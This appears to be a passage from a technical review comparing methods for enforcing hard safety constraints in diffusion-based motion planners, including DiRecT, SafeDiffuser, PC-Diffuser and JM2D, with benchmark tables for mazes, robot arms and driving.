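Giaretta and colleagues built DiRecT around their objection to constraining noisy plans. They treat denoising as a random process that a controller can nudge. The ideal controller would minimise the expected soft cost of the finished plan plus the total size of its nudges, and every finished plan would have to lie in $S$. This is a problem in stochastic optimal control, the theory of steering random processes, and it is too hard to solve exactly. DiRecT approximates it at each noise level:

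1. It takes an ordinary denoising step and computes the clean estimate $\hat\tau^0$.
2. It finds the allowed plan $\tau^\ast$ that minimises
$$\lambda\, C(\tau) + w_i\,\lVert \tau - \hat\tau^0 \rVert^2 \quad\text{over } \tau \in S .$$
3. It moves the noisy plan by $\sqrt{1-\sigma_i^2}\,(\tau^\ast - \hat\tau^0)$, and at the last step returns $\tau^\ast$ itself.

Here $C$ contains only preferences, such as one for a short path. The weight $\lambda$ affects which allowed plan the sampler selects, but it can't make the sampler select a forbidden one. The weight $w_i$ grows as the noise falls, so preferences influence the rough shape of the plan more than its details.

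The returned plan is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint if the solver finds an allowed solution to the last optimisation problem, even if the constraint set isn't convex. This is almost true by construction, and it would also hold for a planner that ignored the constraint until the end and then projected the plan onto the constraint set once. Enforcing the constraint in earlier steps can therefore only help by improving the quality of the plans.

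To test this, Giaretta and colleagues added new obstacles to a maze and ran 100 trials per method in an easier layout ("broad") and a harder one ("narrow"). They estimated a linear model of the ball's movement from the recordings and included it in every guided method as an additional penalty or constraint. A simple controller drove the ball along each plan. A score of 1 matches a reference expert.

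| Method | Safe plans, broad / narrow | Safe executions, broad / narrow | Score, broad / narrow | Seconds per plan, broad / narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraint | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1.60 / 1.60 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Penalty on the clean estimate | 4% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 1.59 / 1.62 | 3.6 / 3.6 |
| Projection | 100% / 42% | 22% / 78% | 1.12 / 0.16 | 46 / 113 |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 100% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 1.19 / 0.74 | 149 / 510 |
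| SafeDiffuser, with slack | 100% / 76% | 52% / 37% | 0.91 / 1.16 | 487 / 1,424 |
| DiRecT | 100% / 100% | 97% / 94% | 1.50 / 1.62 | 18 / 98 |

In the broad layout, projection and SafeDiffuser made only safe plans, yet most executions with projection and with the basic version of SafeDiffuser hit an obstacle. Giaretta and colleagues explain that these methods met the new constraints by producing plans unlike the training data, and that the plans often passed through the original maze walls, so the ball couldn't follow them. The written constraint didn't include the walls because the planner had learned them from the recordings. Enforcing one rule exactly can therefore make a planner break another rule that it had only learned.

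In the narrow layout, the solver often failed to find an allowed plan within its 200 iterations. Projection still gave 78% safe executions, but it scored only 0.16, so the ball probably rarely reached the goal. The running times are partly due to the general-purpose solver that Giaretta and colleagues used for the linear movement model, so they probably overstate how long SafeDiffuser takes in simpler settings. DiRecT was also 5 to 27 times slower than the penalty, and although its plans were safe, 3 and 6 of the 100 executions hit an obstacle.

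A test with two simulated agents, each pushing a T-shaped block to a target, combined a hard speed limit with a soft preference for different routes. With the preference alone, 59% of samples obeyed the limit and the task score was 0.907 out of 1. Adding projection raised compliance to 100% but lowered the score to 0.890, while DiRecT reached 100% compliance with a score of 0.924. We would expect full compliance here because the set of allowed trajectories is convex. Sampling took 0.37 to 0.49 seconds per sample with enforcement and 0.14 seconds without it.

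### Applying the barrier to the executed motion

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, argue that SafeDiffuser certifies safety over the wrong sequence, since the order of the denoising steps is unrelated to the order in which a car moves. Their planner for self-driving cars applies the barrier inequality over driving time instead. At each noise level, it simulates a car following the clean estimate. A feedback controller chooses the steering and acceleration, and the kinematic bicycle model, a standard model of a car, computes the resulting motion. The planner then adds noise to the simulated path and continues denoising, so the network can adapt to the correction.

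The barrier $h$ treats each car as a line segment from its rear to its front, and measures the shortest distance between two segments minus a safety margin. The filter leaves the steering alone and changes only the speed $v$. It chooses the speed closest to the planned one that satisfies

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial v}\,v \;\ge\; -\kappa\,h$$

for every nearby car, where $\partial h/\partial v$ is how fast the margin changes per unit of speed. Ku and Lyu prove that a suitable speed always exists while the car is safe. If driving forward increases the margin, any speed will do, and if it reduces the margin, the car can stop. A car that starts safe therefore stays safe.

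This guarantee covers the simulated execution, not just the plan, but it depends on strong assumptions. The formula for the changing margin includes only the planner's own car, so stopping does not preserve the distance to a moving car, which can drive into the stationary one. The proof also assumes that the car can reach any speed instantly, with no limit on braking. It requires a single closest pair of points between the two segments, which is not the case for cars side by side in parallel lanes, and it assumes that the bicycle model is accurate.

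Ku and Lyu tested the planner on nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. They chose the 68 scenarios in which the original diffusion planner collided. The benchmark's composite score runs from 0 to 1 and includes progress and comfort.

| Method | Collisions | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Penalty guidance | 74.3% | 0.15 |
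| SafeDiffuser, three versions | 78.6 to 88.6% | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Predictive control with a barrier | 79.3% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.3% | 0.59 |

The baselines' percentages correspond to 70 scenarios, not 68, but the gap is large enough that this hardly matters. The percentages don't describe ordinary driving, because the scenarios are ones where the original planner fails. On the full set of validation scenarios, PC-Diffuser raised the composite score from 0.83 to 0.88, so the filter didn't make the car drive too cautiously. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions mostly to simulated cars that close in on the planner's car from all sides, which is the case their theorem doesn't cover.

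Applying the filter once, to the finished plan, gave 16.9% collisions and took 1.5 times as long as the original planner. Applying it at every noise level took five times as long, which allows only two plans per second. When Ku and Lyu replaced the simulated drive with a simple rule for moving along the path, collisions rose to 21.3%. That rate is still far below those of the other methods, perhaps because the car kept to the planned path. In one scenario, the predictive controller avoided a collision by swerving into the oncoming lane.

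### Sampling a plan together with its backup

Another way to protect the execution is a safety filter, a separate program that checks each plan before the robot acts and overrides it with a backup action if necessary. The filter can be reliable, but a planner that ignores it may propose plans for which no safe backup exists. Jung and colleagues sample the plan $\tau$ and the backup $k$ together, from

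$$p(\tau, k) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\,p(k)\,V(\tau,k),$$

where $V$ is zero if the pair breaks the constraint and otherwise grows with the quality of the backup. At each noise level, their method (JM2D) generates many finished plans and backups, computes $V$ for the pairs, and averages the corresponding scores with $V$ as the weight. It needs no gradient of $V$, so $V$ can contain a yes-or-no rule.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that sampling does not guarantee that the constraint is met. If the final pair breaks the constraint, an ordinary optimisation step repairs it. The safety guarantee comes entirely from the filter, and holds during execution to the extent that the filter's model of the robot and its surroundings is accurate.

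The JM2D experiments used a maze with thicker walls than those in the training data. Neither JM2D nor an ordinary filter that checks plans afterwards allowed a collision. With a good backup, JM2D succeeded in 94% of 50 attempts and the ordinary filter in 90%. The filter intervened in 24% of timesteps with JM2D, compared with 52% without it. When the backup could accelerate only in certain directions, the ordinary filter's success fell to about 60%, while JM2D reached 76% and 88% in the two versions. Joint sampling therefore improves performance, while the ordinary filter already guarantees that there are no collisions. Joint sampling is slower because it has to finish many plans at every noise level, and it works only if some of the model's own plans satisfy the constraint.

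### Scheduling penalties and projection

MD-COAS, the planner in *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), combines a constraint penalty with projection and has no trained network. It calculates the score by simulating many candidate movements with a known model of the robot and averaging them, giving more weight to those with lower objective values. The penalty weight rises while the candidates keep violating the constraint and falls once they comply. MD-COAS also projects candidates more often when violations are common, within a fixed limit on computation.

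Each projection replaces the curved constraints with straight-line approximations and solves a quadratic program. He and colleagues prove that, if the quadratic program has a solution, the corrected candidate breaks a selected constraint by at most the solver's tolerance plus the approximation error. They also prove that the expected violation shrinks towards a floor set by those errors. That second proof assumes one random decision about whether to project the whole batch, while the algorithm decides separately for each candidate. Neither result guarantees that the final plan is safe, because averaging the candidates afterwards can put the plan back in an obstacle.

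In flat maps where obstacles covered up to about 16% of the area, MD-COAS always produced safe and successful plans. In the hardest maps, with up to 33% covered by irregular obstacles, it succeeded about half the time, which was better than the other planners tested. A version with only the adaptive penalty did worse in the tight maps. On a simulated seven-joint arm, MD-COAS succeeded every time at all three obstacle sizes. As the obstacles grew, the success rate fell from 98% to 82% for a planner with a soft barrier, and from 100% to 73% for one that applied a barrier at each timestep. Both took about a third of MD-COAS's planning time.

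### Direct comparisons with penalties

The table gives the percentage of executed runs that broke no constraint. Jung and colleagues also required the arm to reach its target, and ran 500 trials per setting. Both arm tests use the same benchmark, in which a robot arm must reach a line while avoiding pillars and added obstacles that are not in the training data.

| Test | Penalty | Projection | SafeDiffuser | The paper's own method |
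|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, broad (Giaretta and colleagues) | 4 | 22 | 4 to 52 | 97 |
| Maze, narrow (Giaretta and colleagues) | 0 | 78 | 0 to 37 | 94 |
| Arm (Giaretta and colleagues) | 88 | 77 | 37 | 100 |
| Arm, one added obstacle region (Jung and colleagues) | 13 | 87 | 15 | 77 |
| Arm, cluttered (Jung and colleagues) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 75 |
| Driving (Ku and Lyu) | 26 | – | 11 to 21 | 90 |

Enforcing constraints doesn't reliably work better than penalizing violations. SafeDiffuser and projection both did worse than the penalty in the arm test by Giaretta and colleagues, and SafeDiffuser also did worse than the penalty in the driving test. Each paper's own method wins in all but one row, as we would expect when researchers choose the tests and tune their own method most carefully.

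Success rates with the penalty on the arm range from 2% to 88%, largely because planners evaluate it at different points. Jung and colleagues used a method that evaluates it on the noisy plan. Giaretta and colleagues evaluated it on an estimate of the clean plan, and when they used the noisy plan instead, success fell from 88% to 0%. The choice also had a large effect in JM2D, which weights samples instead of following a gradient. Its success rate in the cluttered scene was 1% when it took no extra denoising steps before evaluating the constraint and 73% when it took ten. A penalty evaluated on a good estimate of the clean plan can therefore be safer than a constraint enforced on noisy plans.

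The 2% for the penalty and 75% for JM2D also show that a method without a guarantee can outperform one with a guarantee. In the cluttered scene, the projection method used a linear model of the arm and widened the obstacles to allow for the model's errors, which left it almost no room to plan. JM2D ran without a backup in this test and enforced no constraints, but it stayed close to movements the arm could make.

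The penalty isn't always faster either. On the arm, Giaretta and colleagues measured 6.6 seconds for the penalty on the clean estimate, 1.4 for projection and 0.7 for DiRecT. Unlike the other two methods, the penalty requires differentiating through the network.

### When constraints conflict

None of the guarantees above covers the case where no plan meets all the enforced constraints. Suppose the robot has to pass between a wall and the puddle, staying 0.6 metres from each, but the passage is 1 metre wide. Projection then has no allowed plan to move to. SafeDiffuser's quadratic program has one inequality per constraint and may have no solution. In JM2D, every weight is zero, so the average is undefined.

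*MA-SafeDiffuser* includes a lemma for combining barriers, but its theorems assume that a solution exists. *PC-Diffuser* avoids conflicts between the constraints for nearby cars as long as those cars stand still, because stopping then satisfies every inequality. Stopping does not satisfy them all when traffic is closing in from both the front and the rear.

The usual remedy for conflicting constraints is to add slack, which allows some violation but penalizes it. Xiao and colleagues penalize the square of the slack, while the multi-robot version of DiRecT penalizes its sum, with a weight that increases as the solver runs. In the narrow passage, the squared penalty puts the robot exactly in the middle, 0.1 metres too close to both the wall and the puddle. The summed penalty is the same anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 metres from the wall, so it doesn't determine where in that range the robot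 goes. Both methods turn the constraints back into penalties, so someone has to decide whether keeping clear of the wall matters more than keeping clear of the puddle.

Conflicts can also arise when the solver fails to find an allowed plan that exists. Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *D-SafeMPC*, observe that a controller that starts from a poor diffusion plan may never converge to a safe one. They run the controller at every denoising step, so the plan improves gradually and the controller has a better starting point each time. They report better safety and success than earlier methods on a simulated robot arm, and also tested the planner on a real arm.

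If no plan passes, the robot needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the planner, such as stopping. Stopping is usually acceptable for a robot with a box in an empty room, but Ku and Lyu warn that emergency braking in dense traffic can itself be dangerous.
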